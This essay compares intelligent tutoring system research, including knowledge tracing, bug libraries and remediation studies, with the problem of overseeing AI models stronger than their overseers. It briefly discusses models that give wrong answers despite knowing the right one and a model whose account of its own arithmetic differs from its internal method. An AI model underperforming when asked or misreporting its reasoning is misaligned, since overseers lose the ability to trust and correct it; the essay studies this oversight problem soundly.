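# What research on intelligent tutoring systems teaches about overseeing AI models stronger than their overseers

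## Tutoring systems and the problem of supervising stronger models

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that teaches by tracking a learner's work and adapting its feedback and problems to what it infers the learner knows. Researchers have built such systems since 1970, at first mostly for mathematics, computer programming and electronics. The program cannot observe the learner's knowledge directly. It receives only keystrokes and answers, and must infer what produced them.

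People who supervise large AI models are in a similar position. They read a model's output and must judge whether it reflects ignorance, a faulty method, or perhaps an aim that nobody intended. Researchers have studied inferences of this kind in tutoring for fifty years, so their work is a natural place to look for help. But a tutor usually knows the subject better than the learner, while the overseer of an advanced model may not know it better than the model. It is unclear how much of the tutoring research still applies in that case.

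### The four parts of a tutoring system

*Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, 1997) divides the classic design into four parts, whose names vary from author to author. The expert model can solve the problems or recognise correct work. The student model records what each learner knows and gets wrong. A set of teaching rules determines what the program does next, and the learner works in the interface.

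The example in all four is an algebra exercise from *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (Corbett, 2002). A blimp at 8,500 feet begins to descend at 250 feet a minute. A hot-air balloon below it is at 350 feet and rising at 90 feet a minute. The first question asks how long the blimp takes to descend to a height of one mile. The pupil has a worksheet much like a spreadsheet, a graph, and a window for solving equations. In the worksheet, the pupil has to label the columns, choose the units and write an expression for the height of each airship (8500 − 250X for the blimp, where X is the time in minutes), which gives the program much of the pupil's reasoning to work with. *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, 2010) describes the purpose of such interfaces as making "thinking visible".

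To answer the question, the pupil converts one mile to 5,280 feet and sets up the equation 5280 = 8500 − 250X. Subtracting 8,500 from both sides gives −3220 = −250X, and dividing by −250 gives X = 12.88 minutes. The expert model contains IF–THEN rules for steps like these. One rule is, in effect, IF the goal is to solve X + a = b for X, THEN subtract a from both sides.

After each entry, the program uses its rules to generate every allowed next move from the current state of the problem, then compares the pupil's move with them. This is called model tracing. The rules have to cover different routes, since some pupils skip the equation and type (5280 − 8500)/−250 straight into the time column, which the tutor also accepts. The tutor flags in red any move that its correct rules cannot produce, such as entering 1 instead of 5,280 because the pupil forgot the conversion. If the designers have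 also written a rule for that mistake, a short message about it appears.

The program also uses this comparison to update the student model. Each time the exercise calls for a rule, the program revises its estimate of the probability that the pupil has learned that rule, and a "skill meter" in the corner of the screen shows the estimates as bars. Some student models record false beliefs as well as gaps in knowledge. The teaching rules use all this information. During a problem, they give hints when the pupil asks, at three levels: a goal to aim for, general advice on reaching it, and concrete instructions for the step. Between problems, they choose the exercise that gives the most practice on rules the pupil hasn't mastered, until the pupil has mastered every rule in the section.

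VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes a tutoring system as two loops, an outer one over tasks and an inner one over the steps within each task. It also distinguishes a step, which is an on-screen action the computer can record, from a learning event, which is the unobservable mental act behind it. A pupil who goes from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46 has taken one step, but plausibly through three mental events: setting up the division, working out a long decimal, and rounding. If the pupil writes 18.45 instead, a tutor with a rule for bad rounding can identify the rounding as the error, while a tutor with coarser rules can report only that something is wrong. So even when a tutor has full command of the subject, what it can infer depends on how finely its designers have analysed the thinking involved.

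Knowing the subject is not enough either. Corbett and colleagues describe SOPHIE I, a 1973 tutor for electronic troubleshooting that evaluated students' measurements by solving sets of equations. It could recommend the best action at any point, but people do not find faults by solving equations, and students had to work out the reasons for themselves. From this case and a similar one in medicine, Corbett and colleagues conclude that an expert model should solve problems the way students do. This requirement, which comes on top of skill, is awkward to apply when the learner is a machine.

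### From SCHOLAR to language models

The first intelligent tutoring program was SCHOLAR, which Jaime Carbonell described in 1970. It held a typed conversation about the geography of South America, in which either side could ask questions. Conversation was very hard to program, and most of SCHOLAR's successors dropped it in favour of coached practice, in which the system sets a problem and helps the learner through it. The Cognitive Tutors, the family to which the blimp exercise belongs, grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University on tutors for geometry, algebra and the programming language LISP. According to Corbett, more than 125,000 students in 38 American states were using the algebra and geometry courses by 2001–02. Aleven put the figure for Cognitive Tutors at about 500,000 students a year in 2010. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2021) reports that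 pupils spend about 40 percent of their course time with the software, with a teacher in the room, and the rest on other classroom work.

Language models have since brought conversation back to tutoring systems. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes most earlier systems as essentially adaptive problem sets with feedback and hints, and contrasts them with newer tutors such as Rori, a mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp, and Khan Academy's Khanmigo. Anyone can now build a conversational tutor quickly, but there are still few thorough evaluations.

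The field took the human tutor as its standard from the beginning. The usual reference is Benjamin Bloom's 1984 estimate that individual tutoring can raise achievement by as much as two standard deviations. Researchers report nearly all the evidence on tutoring as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If an ordinary class averages 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and a tutored class averages 70, the effect size is 1. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 84% of the tutored pupils score above the ordinary class's average. At an effect size of 2, about 98% do. One weakness of the measure is that two studies can report different effect sizes for the same gain in marks. If the scores in this example had spread twice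 as widely, the same 10-point gain would have given an effect size of only 0.5.

### Training and supervising a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large collection of numbers called weights, and training consists of adjusting them.

Training by examples starts from existing text. If that text is the blimp exercise with a worked solution underneath, the training program compares the model's prediction of each next piece of the solution with the actual piece, then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual piece more probable. Developers first do this with an enormous amount of ordinary text. They then repeat it with a smaller set of good answers, which teaches the model to respond to a question rather than just continue a document.

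Training by reward needs no worked solution. The model attempts the exercise many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, an automatic check (such as whether the final answer is 12.88) or a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The training program then adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody has to explain, or even know, what was wrong with a low-scoring attempt.

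Both methods rely on whoever supplies the examples and scores, which becomes a problem once the model is better at the task than they are. A model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can still outperform that supervisor, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. The general problem is known as scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines as the supervision of "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". In the paper's sense, supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay reliable after models reach broadly human level.

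An older definition, from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, concerns how to make good use of limited human attention instead. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote both definitions and expect the shortage of attention to become a problem first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and reviewers may have far more code than they can check long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand. Bodkin and colleagues also note that scalable oversight methods have made progress in limited settings, but that no frontier lab has been documented using them in production.

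Good human tutors are scarce and expensive, but a program that holds an expert's rules can give every pupil individual attention at once. The classic tutoring system was designed to address this shortage of attention, not a shortage of expertise.

### The overseer as tutor

If the overseer is the tutor and the AI model is the learner, three of the four parts of a tutoring system carry over fairly easily. The interface is whatever the overseer can observe of the model's work: its answers, its code and the reasoning it writes out. The teaching rules are the policy for choosing labels, rewards and critiques. The student model is the overseer's understanding of what the AI model can do and where it goes wrong. The fourth part, the expert model, is the overseer's own grasp of the subject, plus any tools that extend it, and it may be missing. The lesson of SOPHIE I also applies, because a language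 model may reach its answers by a route no person would take, so an overseer who is competent in the subject may still misread the work.

Two large differences between a pupil and a model favour the overseer. The first is that people can copy a model, reset it and test it thousands of times. A pupil remembers the problems they have seen. VanLehn remarks that learners also spoil problems for one another by boasting to friends about how they solved them, and that a tutor may need 500 problems to fill one semester. A model restored to an earlier state has no memory of the test. An overseer can pose the blimp question a thousand times, change the heights and speeds, leave out the word "mile", and count how often each kind of error turns up. Bowman and colleagues mention simple versions of this, in which people question a model for consistency or compare several of its answers to the same query.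 However, a model with a settled false belief will give the same wrong answer every time, and an overseer who does not know the right answer may mistake that consistency for reliability.

The second difference is that developers can inspect and change a model's weights, whereas a teacher can influence a pupil's mind only through what the pupil reads, hears or does. How much this helps depends on what developers can learn from the weights. In a 2025 paper quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell hold that nobody can yet determine a system's behaviour from its parameters. Outside overseers may have no access to the weights. In the first experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants could only converse with the model.

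### The argument from tutoring to oversight

The case for borrowing from tutoring research comes down to four premises:

1. Tutoring improves learners.
2. It does so by diagnosing and repairing the hidden errors behind their wrong answers.
3. Overseers of AI models face the same problem of inference.
4. The method does not depend on the tutor's knowing more than the learner.

If all four hold, the methods of tutoring should help people supervise models that are stronger than they are. The following sections test them.

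This argument is an analogy between two literatures, not a summary of an established research programme. Bowman and colleagues take their experimental design from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, and the techniques they list, such as debate between models, come from AI safety research. Cognitive Tutors grew out of a psychological theory of how people acquire skills. Recent authors who combine language models with tutoring, such as Vanacore and colleagues, make the model the tutor and a person the learner. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose come closer in one respect, because an independent examiner questions people about a piece of AI research, much as in a thesis defence, to find out what they really understand. But the examiner questions the developers responsible for the work, not the model.

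Of the four premises, the first has the most evidence, though Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), reviewing ten years of their own systems in *Cognitive Tutors*, say only that early evaluations "usually, but not always" showed significant gains. Whether tutoring helps also depends on what counts as improvement. Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Pedagogy-driven Evaluation of Generative AI-powered Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised mathematics with the language model GPT-4 as a tutor solved 48% more practice problems correctly, but then scored 17% lower on tests taken without it. An overseer who looked only at their performance under supervision would have wrongly concluded that they had learned more.

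Corbett and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their own tutors, which were among the field's successes, did not try to diagnose misconceptions. The second premise sounds like a description of what tutors do, but these tutors worked by some means other than the repair of false beliefs it describes.

On the third point, the two inferences have the same form, but the overseer has more possible causes to choose between. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little further training or a few examples in the prompt, gets it to perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but still does badly when simply asked. A model may therefore give a wrong answer even though it knows the right one. An algebra tutor records which rules a pupil has learned, but it has no category for a pupil who can solve the problem and gives a different answer anyway.

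The fourth premise is the most likely to fail, and the blimp exercise shows why. In model tracing, a step is correct if the expert model can generate it. VanLehn points out that designers must decide what to do with a step the program does not recognise. The algebra tutor marks it wrong, on the assumption that its rules cover every correct move. SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, accepts it, on the assumption that students will sometimes find new solutions. When the learner is stronger than the tutor, the algebra tutor's policy marks correct original work wrong, while SQL-Tutor's accepts errors that the tutor cannot recognise.

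This problem has a partial solution, because recognising correct work can take less knowledge than producing it. Aleven describes a small tutor for adding fractions that must accept any valid common denominator for 1/6 and 3/8, whether 24, 48 or 624. The tutor uses a rule that checks whether both 6 and 8 divide the number the pupil typed, since a common multiple the program picked at random might not match the pupil's. The rule accepts 624 even if its designers never thought of that number, and rejects 14, which pupils often get by mistakenly adding the denominators. This works only because the designers knew exactly what makes a common denominator correct.

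## Inferring what a learner knows and gets wrong

A rule that rejects 14 as a common denominator for 1/6 and 3/8 catches the mistake but does not explain it. The pupil may have added the denominators, mistyped 24, or guessed. Diagnosis means working out which of these happened, and VanLehn (1987), in *Student Modelling*, describes it as problem solving in reverse. Solving a problem means using knowledge to produce an answer, while diagnosis has to recover that knowledge from the problem and the answer. Diagnosis is harder because quite different states of knowledge can produce the same answer.

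In VanLehn's scheme, a learner can differ from an expert in two ways. A missing conception is expert knowledge the learner lacks, such as how to borrow in subtraction. A misconception is a belief the learner holds but the expert does not, such as that you always subtract the smaller digit from the larger.

### Overlay models and knowledge tracing

A student model that records only missing conceptions represents the learner's knowledge as a part of the expert's. VanLehn compares it to a sheet of paper with holes, laid over the expert model so that only some of the knowledge shows through, which is why it is called an overlay model. It was the most common kind in 1987, and the skill meter in the blimp exercise displays one. An overlay can't represent anything the learner knows that the expert doesn't, though this hardly matters in school algebra.

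The Cognitive Tutors keep their overlay up to date by a method known as Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set out in full. For each rule in the expert model, a pupil is either in the learned state or in the unlearned state. The program cannot see which, so it keeps a probability, L, that the pupil has learned the rule. It needs four numbers for each rule:

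- the prior, L₀, which is the probability that a pupil knows the rule before the first exercise that calls for it
- the learning rate, T, which is the probability that a pupil who doesn't know the rule learns it at any one opportunity to use it
- the slip rate, S, which is the probability that a pupil who knows the rule gets the step wrong anyway
- the guess rate, G, which is the probability that a pupil who doesn't know the rule gets the step right anyway

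Suppose the rule is to subtract the same number from both sides of an equation, and the prior is 0.4, the slip rate 0.1, the guess rate 0.2 and the learning rate 0.15. Out of 100 new pupils, 40 know the rule, and 36 of them get the first step right. Of the 60 who don't know it, 12 guess right. That makes 48 right answers, 36 of them from pupils who know the rule, so a right answer raises the probability that a pupil knows it from 0.4 to 36/48, or 0.75. The pupil may also have learned the rule from the exercise, so the program adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to 0.79.

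A wrong answer works the same way. Four of the 40 pupils who know the rule slip, and 48 of the other 60 get the step wrong, so the probability falls to 4/52, or 0.08. The learning step then raises it to 0.22. In general, after a right answer the program computes

L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and after a wrong one

L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

In both cases it then allows for learning:

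new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The tutor keeps setting exercises on a rule until L reaches 0.95. With these numbers, a pupil who gets the first two steps right reaches 0.952. A pupil who gets the first step wrong then needs three right answers to reach the threshold.

The method makes the strong assumptions that pupils never forget a rule and that they are as likely to learn from a step they got wrong as from one they got right. The designers choose the four numbers that best fit the record of right and wrong answers from a representative group of earlier pupils. The program later adjusts these numbers for each pupil, using the number of errors the pupil makes on a fixed set of problems at the start of each section.

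The fitting can go wrong in a way that the answers do not reveal. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, pointed out that an infinite family of parameter values can make identical predictions about pupils' performance while disagreeing about what the pupils know. The numbers above have such a rival:

| | First set | Rival set |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Guess rate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
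| Slip rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Learning rate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pupils expected to be right on the first, second and third exercise | 48%, 54%, 60% | 48%, 54%, 60% |
| Estimate after one right answer | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Right answers in a row needed to reach 0.95 | 2 | 5 |

Under the first set, many pupils already know the rule and few guess well, while the second set assumes the reverse. Both predict exactly the same rate of improvement for the class, yet a tutor using one set would let a pupil move on after two right answers and a tutor using the other would require five. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* attributes this to the average curve having three parameters, not four. These are where the curve ends up, how far below that it starts, and how fast it closes the gap. A lower prior and a higher guess rate can leave all three unchanged.

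*The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) argues that this is not an identifiability problem, because under mild conditions the data do determine the parameters. The example in the table supports this. The two parameter sets give the same average result on each exercise but different probabilities for sequences of answers. Under the first set, about 36% of pupils should get both of the first two exercises right, compared with 29% under the rival set. A designer who fits whole sequences from enough pupils can therefore tell the two sets apart. The objection seems right about the mathematical model, but it assumes that real pupils switch from unlearned to learned in the way the equations require, and fitting the model can't guarantee that.

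Later versions dropped the two states. Deep Knowledge Tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a neural network that reads a pupil's exercises and answers in order and keeps a running summary of them as a long list of numbers. The network can learn, without a designer specifying it, that success on one kind of exercise predicts success on another, or that a recent success counts for more than an old one. But no number in the summary stands for knowing how to subtract from both sides. Khajah, in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, calls such models uninterpretable, and gets close to their accuracy by extending the Bayesian method to allow for pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exercises. A good prediction may be enough for a tutor that only has to choose the next exercise, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know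 why the learner fails.

### BUGGY and the search for faulty procedures

Knowledge tracing reduces every answer to right or wrong, but a wrong answer usually contains more information than that. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher had thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic errors were random. On a word problem that required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, he wrote 3191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

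He had set the problem up correctly, but whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the units digit. So 5 + 8 = 13 gave him a 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave another 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. He did the same in multiplication. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

Brown and colleagues call a faulty procedure of this kind a bug. A bug has to be precise enough to predict both which problems a pupil will get wrong and the digits the pupil will write. They broke arithmetic down into a network of small procedures, such as finding the difference in a column, borrowing, or lining up the numbers, and stored an average of two or three faulty versions alongside each correct one. With the faulty version of lining up, for example, the program pushes both numbers to the left and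 calculates 185 − 13 as 55. To diagnose a pupil, the program runs the network with each bug in turn, then with combinations of bugs, and keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers. This took about two seconds of computer time in 1977.

The method can identify a pupil's bug only if the pupil has worked problems where that bug gives a different answer from other bugs and from correct subtraction. For example, a pupil with the common bug "smaller from larger" subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A pupil with another common bug, "0 − N = N", borrows correctly except when the top digit is zero, and then copies down the digit below it. Both pupils answer 50 − 27 with 37, so you can't tell from that answer which bug a pupil has. On 83 − 24, the first pupil writes 61, while the second borrows correctly and gets the right answer, 59. On 57 − 23, neither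 bug has any effect, so both pupils appear able to subtract.

Different bugs can produce the same wrong answer, which is easy to miss. *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) lists the most common subtraction bugs, with "smaller from larger" first at 124 occurrences and "0 − N = N" fourth at 40. Its example of "0 − N = N" is 50 − 23 = 33, but a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would write the same answer. A longer problem helps tell bugs apart. Brown and colleagues list more than twenty wrong answers that different bugs produce for 15,300 − 9,522, though some bugs still give the same answer.

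Brown and colleagues turned the network into a game, called BUGGY, to train teachers in diagnosis. The computer plays a pupil with a hidden bug, and the teachers set it problems until they think they have found it. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, both much like the first example. They decided that when a column added up to more than 9, the pupil added the carry digit to the units digit and wrote the result. That fits the example, since 7 + 5 = 12 and 1 + 2 = 3. The program then tested them with 21 + 39, for which their theory gives 51, but the simulated pupil's answer was 15.

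The team tried a wider range of problems only after this failure. One was 51 + 1,707, which the pupil answered with 21. All these answers fit a simpler fault, in which the pupil adds up every digit regardless of its column. The team knew the subject and could set as many test problems as they liked, but they went wrong because they chose problems similar to the one that had suggested their theory. An overseer who can question a model thousands of times could easily make the same mistake on a larger scale.

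BUGGY's successor, DEBUGGY, automated the diagnosis of written tests, and the two programs helped researchers analyse the work of thousands of pupils. One difficulty was separating bugs from slips, which are careless errors that even experts make, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) accepted a new bug only if it accounted for the answers on an entire test, which makes it unlikely that the bug is just a series of slips.

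### Where bugs come from

By the end of 1979 the catalogue contained 89 subtraction bugs. Brown and VanLehn developed Repair Theory to explain why pupils had these bugs and not others. The theory begins with a pupil whose procedure is incomplete, perhaps because the class hasn't reached that lesson yet. Suppose a pupil who has never learned to borrow tries to solve 83 − 24. The procedure requires taking 4 from 3, which the pupil knows is impossible. Brown and VanLehn call such a point an impasse. A computer program would stop there, but a child taking a test usually improvises a way past it, called a repair.

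The theory allows a small set of repairs, all general ways of getting unstuck. The pupil can swap the two digits and take 3 from 4, giving 61, which is the "smaller from larger" bug. The pupil can fall back on counting, reason that taking four apples from three leaves none, and write 60. The pupil can also give up on the problem. The last option is to skip the column, but that would leave a gap inside the answer, which breaks a rule about what proper written work looks like. The theory calls such rules critics, and they rule out any repair that breaks them. The pupil has probably picked them up from the teacher's examples. Some bugs need a second or third repair because the first leads to another impasse.

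On this account, the "smaller from larger" misconception developed from a missing conception. An overlay model would record only that the pupil cannot borrow, while a bug library would record only what the pupil does instead.

Brown and VanLehn generated the incomplete procedures by deleting rules from a correct one, then applied every permitted repair to every impasse. They were not claiming that pupils had once known the whole procedure and forgotten part of it. Of the 33 resulting procedures, 21 were known bugs, ten had never been observed, one was a correct way to subtract, and one was so absurd that experts were sure no child would use it. Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from bugs it predicted before anyone had observed them. When Brown and VanLehn first ran it in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 procedures were known bugs, and observers found more of the predicted ones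 over the next three months.

Repair Theory's coverage was poor, however, as the original paper acknowledges. It produced only 21 of the 89 observed bugs. In its basic form, it cannot derive the bug "0 − N = N", because a pupil with that bug borrows correctly except when the top digit is zero, so there is no obvious missing rule to cause an impasse. The critic that forbids gaps blocks an absurd procedure, but it also blocks a bug that children do have.

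It did predict, surprisingly, that the same pupil would sometimes choose one repair and sometimes another, if the underlying problem was the impasse and any of several repairs would get past it. Researchers later observed this and named it bug migration. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) gives the example of textbooks that introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. A pupil who then meets 365 − 109 cannot satisfy both descriptions. Borrowing from the next column gives the correct answer, 256, and borrowing from the leftmost column gives 166. The pupil might also borrow without reducing any column.

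In a single test, one pupil skipped the reduction on three problems, got the next two of that kind right, and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven later ones. A tutor who diagnosed the pupil from the first few problems would have been wrong about the rest, and one who looked only at the two correct answers might have concluded that the pupil had no difficulty.

Other bugs are stable, and a few last six months or more. In the study VanLehn cites, 49% of third-graders had stable subtraction bugs, compared with 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders. The share with no bugs rose from 19% to 39% and then 60%. About a third of the third- and fourth-graders, and over a quarter of the fifth-graders, were in neither group. VanLehn suggests that a bug becomes stable when pupils treat their own repaired work as an example and learn a false rule from it. This was speculative, and he had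 not yet built it into a working simulation.

Sleeman's *Mis-generalization* (1984) offers a rival explanation for migration, arguing that pupils infer several rules at once from the examples they see. A pupil who watches a teacher turn 3X = 6 into X = 6/3 could conclude that the rule is to divide the number on the right by the number on the left, or to divide the larger by the smaller. If both rules seem equally good, the pupil will switch between them. Sleeman thus attributes migration to having too many rules, while Brown and VanLehn attribute it to having too few. Both would look the same on a test paper, and Sleeman accepts that each explanation may be right in different situations.

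### Errors that are not in the library

Building a bug library takes a lot of work, even for one topic in primary-school arithmetic. Designers can collect bugs from old educational studies or from a theory such as Repair Theory, but the largest source for DEBUGGY was several thousand subtraction tests analyzed by hand, which yielded 104 bugs.

VanLehn warns that the bug library has to be nearly complete. If a pupil has a bug that is not in it, the program looks for a combination of known bugs that fits the answers, rather than reporting a new one, and may completely misdiagnose the pupil. When VanLehn and colleagues added the bugs predicted by Repair Theory to DEBUGGY's library and reanalysed old tests, the new bugs fitted some pupils' answers much better than the earlier diagnoses, which had presumably looked acceptable at the time.

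Sleeman ran into the same problem with algebra. His program's library could diagnose most of the difficulties of 15-year-olds, but when he used the program with 24 pupils a year younger, it failed to diagnose a high percentage of their errors. So he interviewed them. Two had tried to solve 6X = 3X + 12, whose solution is X = 4. One wrote 9X = 12 and explained that he had moved the 3X to the other side. He had forgotten to change its sign, a small fault in an otherwise correct procedure. The other wrote 2X = 9 and could say only that he had done it all in one step.

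The pupil would get that second answer by reading 6X as 6 + X and 3X as 3 + X, and also forgetting to change the sign when moving X across. This pupil has misunderstood algebraic notation, which Sleeman regards as a different kind of error from a faulty step. A search through variations on the correct procedure would have missed it unless someone had thought to include different ways of reading the notation. Sleeman learned more from the interview than from the written work.

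*The Trouble With Error Patterns* reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed to diagnose about half the children they analysed. This is discouraging, because subtraction is the most thoroughly studied skill in the field. But the undiagnosed half includes children who followed no consistent procedure, so the figure does not show that the libraries were missing half the bugs.

Langley and colleagues tried to avoid fixed libraries with ACM, a program that builds bugs from smaller parts. Each bug consists of an action, such as adding ten to a digit, and a set of conditions under which the pupil performs it. With ten possible conditions and five actions, the program can represent about 5,000 bugs. But designers still have to supply the right parts, and having more possible explanations makes it more likely that several will fit.

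Sometimes the learner's answer is not enough for a diagnosis, however good the library is, because the diagnosis depends on what the learner was trying to do. Johnson, Draper and Soloway (1983), in *Classifying Bugs is a Tricky Business*, studied the first working versions of a program that 204 students wrote for a class assignment. In a simplified version of the task, the program has to average daily rainfall figures, ignore negative ones, and stop when the user types 99999. One faulty program works unless the user types a negative number and then 99999, in which case it counts 99999 as a day's rain.

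If the student meant to write an inner loop that keeps asking until it gets a legal value, the program has one bug, a missing check after that loop. If the student meant a simple test that skips negative numbers, it has three: the wrong kind of statement, an extra instruction, and a missing ELSE. Johnson and colleagues think the first reading is clearly more plausible. But when they change the program slightly, it has two bugs on either reading, and the rest of the code does not show which reading is right. Each reading calls for a different explanation to the student. A tutor could ask what the student intended, but that is not always possible when 200 people are working at different terminals.

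By 1990 some researchers doubted that detailed diagnosis was worth the effort. John Self's paper of that year, *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling*, recommends avoiding the hardest parts of the problem where possible. Self argues that a tutoring system should get students to tell it what it needs to know, so that it has less to guess, and should not diagnose errors it cannot treat. He also advises designers to take students' beliefs seriously instead of labelling them as bugs, and to present the system as a collaborator that may be wrong.

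The point about treatment is sound, although whether diagnosis improves teaching is a separate question with its own evidence. Asking the learner worked for Sleeman because a pupil who says he moved 3X across is probably describing what he did. The method is harder to transfer to AI models because a language model's report of what it did needs checking.

### Skill profiles and systematic errors in language models

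Recent tools for profiling language models resemble overlay models. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI systems. A language model labels each question with the ability it requires, and the program groups similar labels into a tree that divides broad abilities into narrower ones. It then identifies the branches where the model under test does badly. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) uses a stronger model to compile a similar profile of the skills missing from a weaker model's solutions, and uses that profile to choose the weaker model's training data.

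Such a profile is more useful than a single overall score, which can hide a serious weakness. It shows where a model fails on questions with known answers, but not what the model does instead. The labels are another source of error, because they describe the skill that a question seems to require. A model that does badly on compound interest questions may understand interest but have trouble with the long decimals in those questions.

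Knowledge tracing would be difficult to apply to a model with fixed weights, because its learning rate is zero and repeated tests all measure the same state. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time. It may know the rule and slip on 30% of its attempts, or not know it and guess right on 70%. Repeating the test gives a more precise estimate of the 70% but doesn't show which explanation is correct. Tutoring researchers can estimate slips and guesses because thousands of pupils, some who know the rule and some who don't, have worked the same exercises. An overseer often has only one model to study, and has to vary the questions instead.

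Language models also make systematic errors that look a lot like bugs. *Can LLMs Subtract Numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pretrained models, which had been through only the first stage of training, where models learn from ordinary text. The models were much worse at subtraction than at addition, and their errors were concentrated in problems where the second number is larger than the first. On those problems they often gave the right digits without the minus sign, as if 27 − 50 were 23. This resembles the "smaller from larger" bug, applied to whole numbers instead of columns.

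But the explanation differed from the child's. Jobanputra and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these could predict whether the result should be negative. The models had the information but often failed to use it in the answer. That is not a missing conception, and it is hard to call it a misconception either. Models with further training in following instructions almost always included the sign. The researchers could find this out because they knew how to subtract, and so knew exactly what to look for inside the models.

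In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the size of the sum, another determines that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Anyone who followed Self's advice and asked the learner would have recorded the wrong procedure. A bug library based on children's addition would contain many faults in carrying but none in the two calculations that produce this model's answer. Tracing of this kind is still unreliable, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

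## Whether diagnosing an error helps to correct it

Diagnosing errors takes a lot of work and often fails, with pupils and with language models. It is worth doing only if a tutor who knows the cause of an error can correct it better than one who just explains the method again. Several experiments provide only modest evidence that knowing the cause helps.

### Explaining the error or reteaching the method

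*Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) describes an algebra tutor that could respond to a wrong answer in two ways. In what the paper calls model-based remediation, the program comments on the particular mistake and then shows the correct method. In reteaching, it shows only the correct method. For a pupil who turned 6X = 3X + 12 into 9X = 12, model-based remediation would point out that the 3X changes sign when it moves to the other side, and then solve the equation. Reteaching would go straight to the solution. Since both show the correct method, comparing them shows what the comment on the mistake adds.

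PIXIE checked its diagnosis before commenting on a mistake, because a comment on one the pupil had not made could cause confusion. It looked for a faulty method that would produce the pupil's answer, showed it to the pupil, and asked whether it resembled what the pupil had done. Pupils often said no. When they did, or when no known faulty method fitted the answer, the program retaught. It did the same when several faulty methods fitted, until Moore and Sleeman added a way to use the pupil's written working to distinguish some of them.

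In *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*, Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989) had human tutors either explain a pupil's particular error or ignore it and reteach the method. According to Nicolson's summary of their three studies in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (1992), the two groups did equally well, and both did better than pupils who got no remediation. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that reteaching seems to work as well as model-based remediation when the teaching is mainly about rules and procedures. They wrote that "'classical' CAI would be as effective as an ITS" in that case, meaning that ordinary teaching programs would do as well as intelligent tutoring systems.

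Nicolson suggests that the explanations of errors in these studies were long and left less time for reteaching. If so, the explanations may have helped, but no more than the reteaching they replaced. A tutor deciding how to spend a lesson would still have little reason to choose explaining errors over reteaching.

Nicolson's own experiment used SUMIT, a program for practising school arithmetic that could diagnose up to 20 bugs in each of the four operations. The experiment compared versions with the diagnosis switched on and off. In both, a wrong digit set off a warning tone, and the child had to enter the right one to continue. With diagnosis on, the program also showed a short message such as "Remember to add in the 1 you've carried from the units". With diagnosis off, the message was a wish for better luck with the next try.

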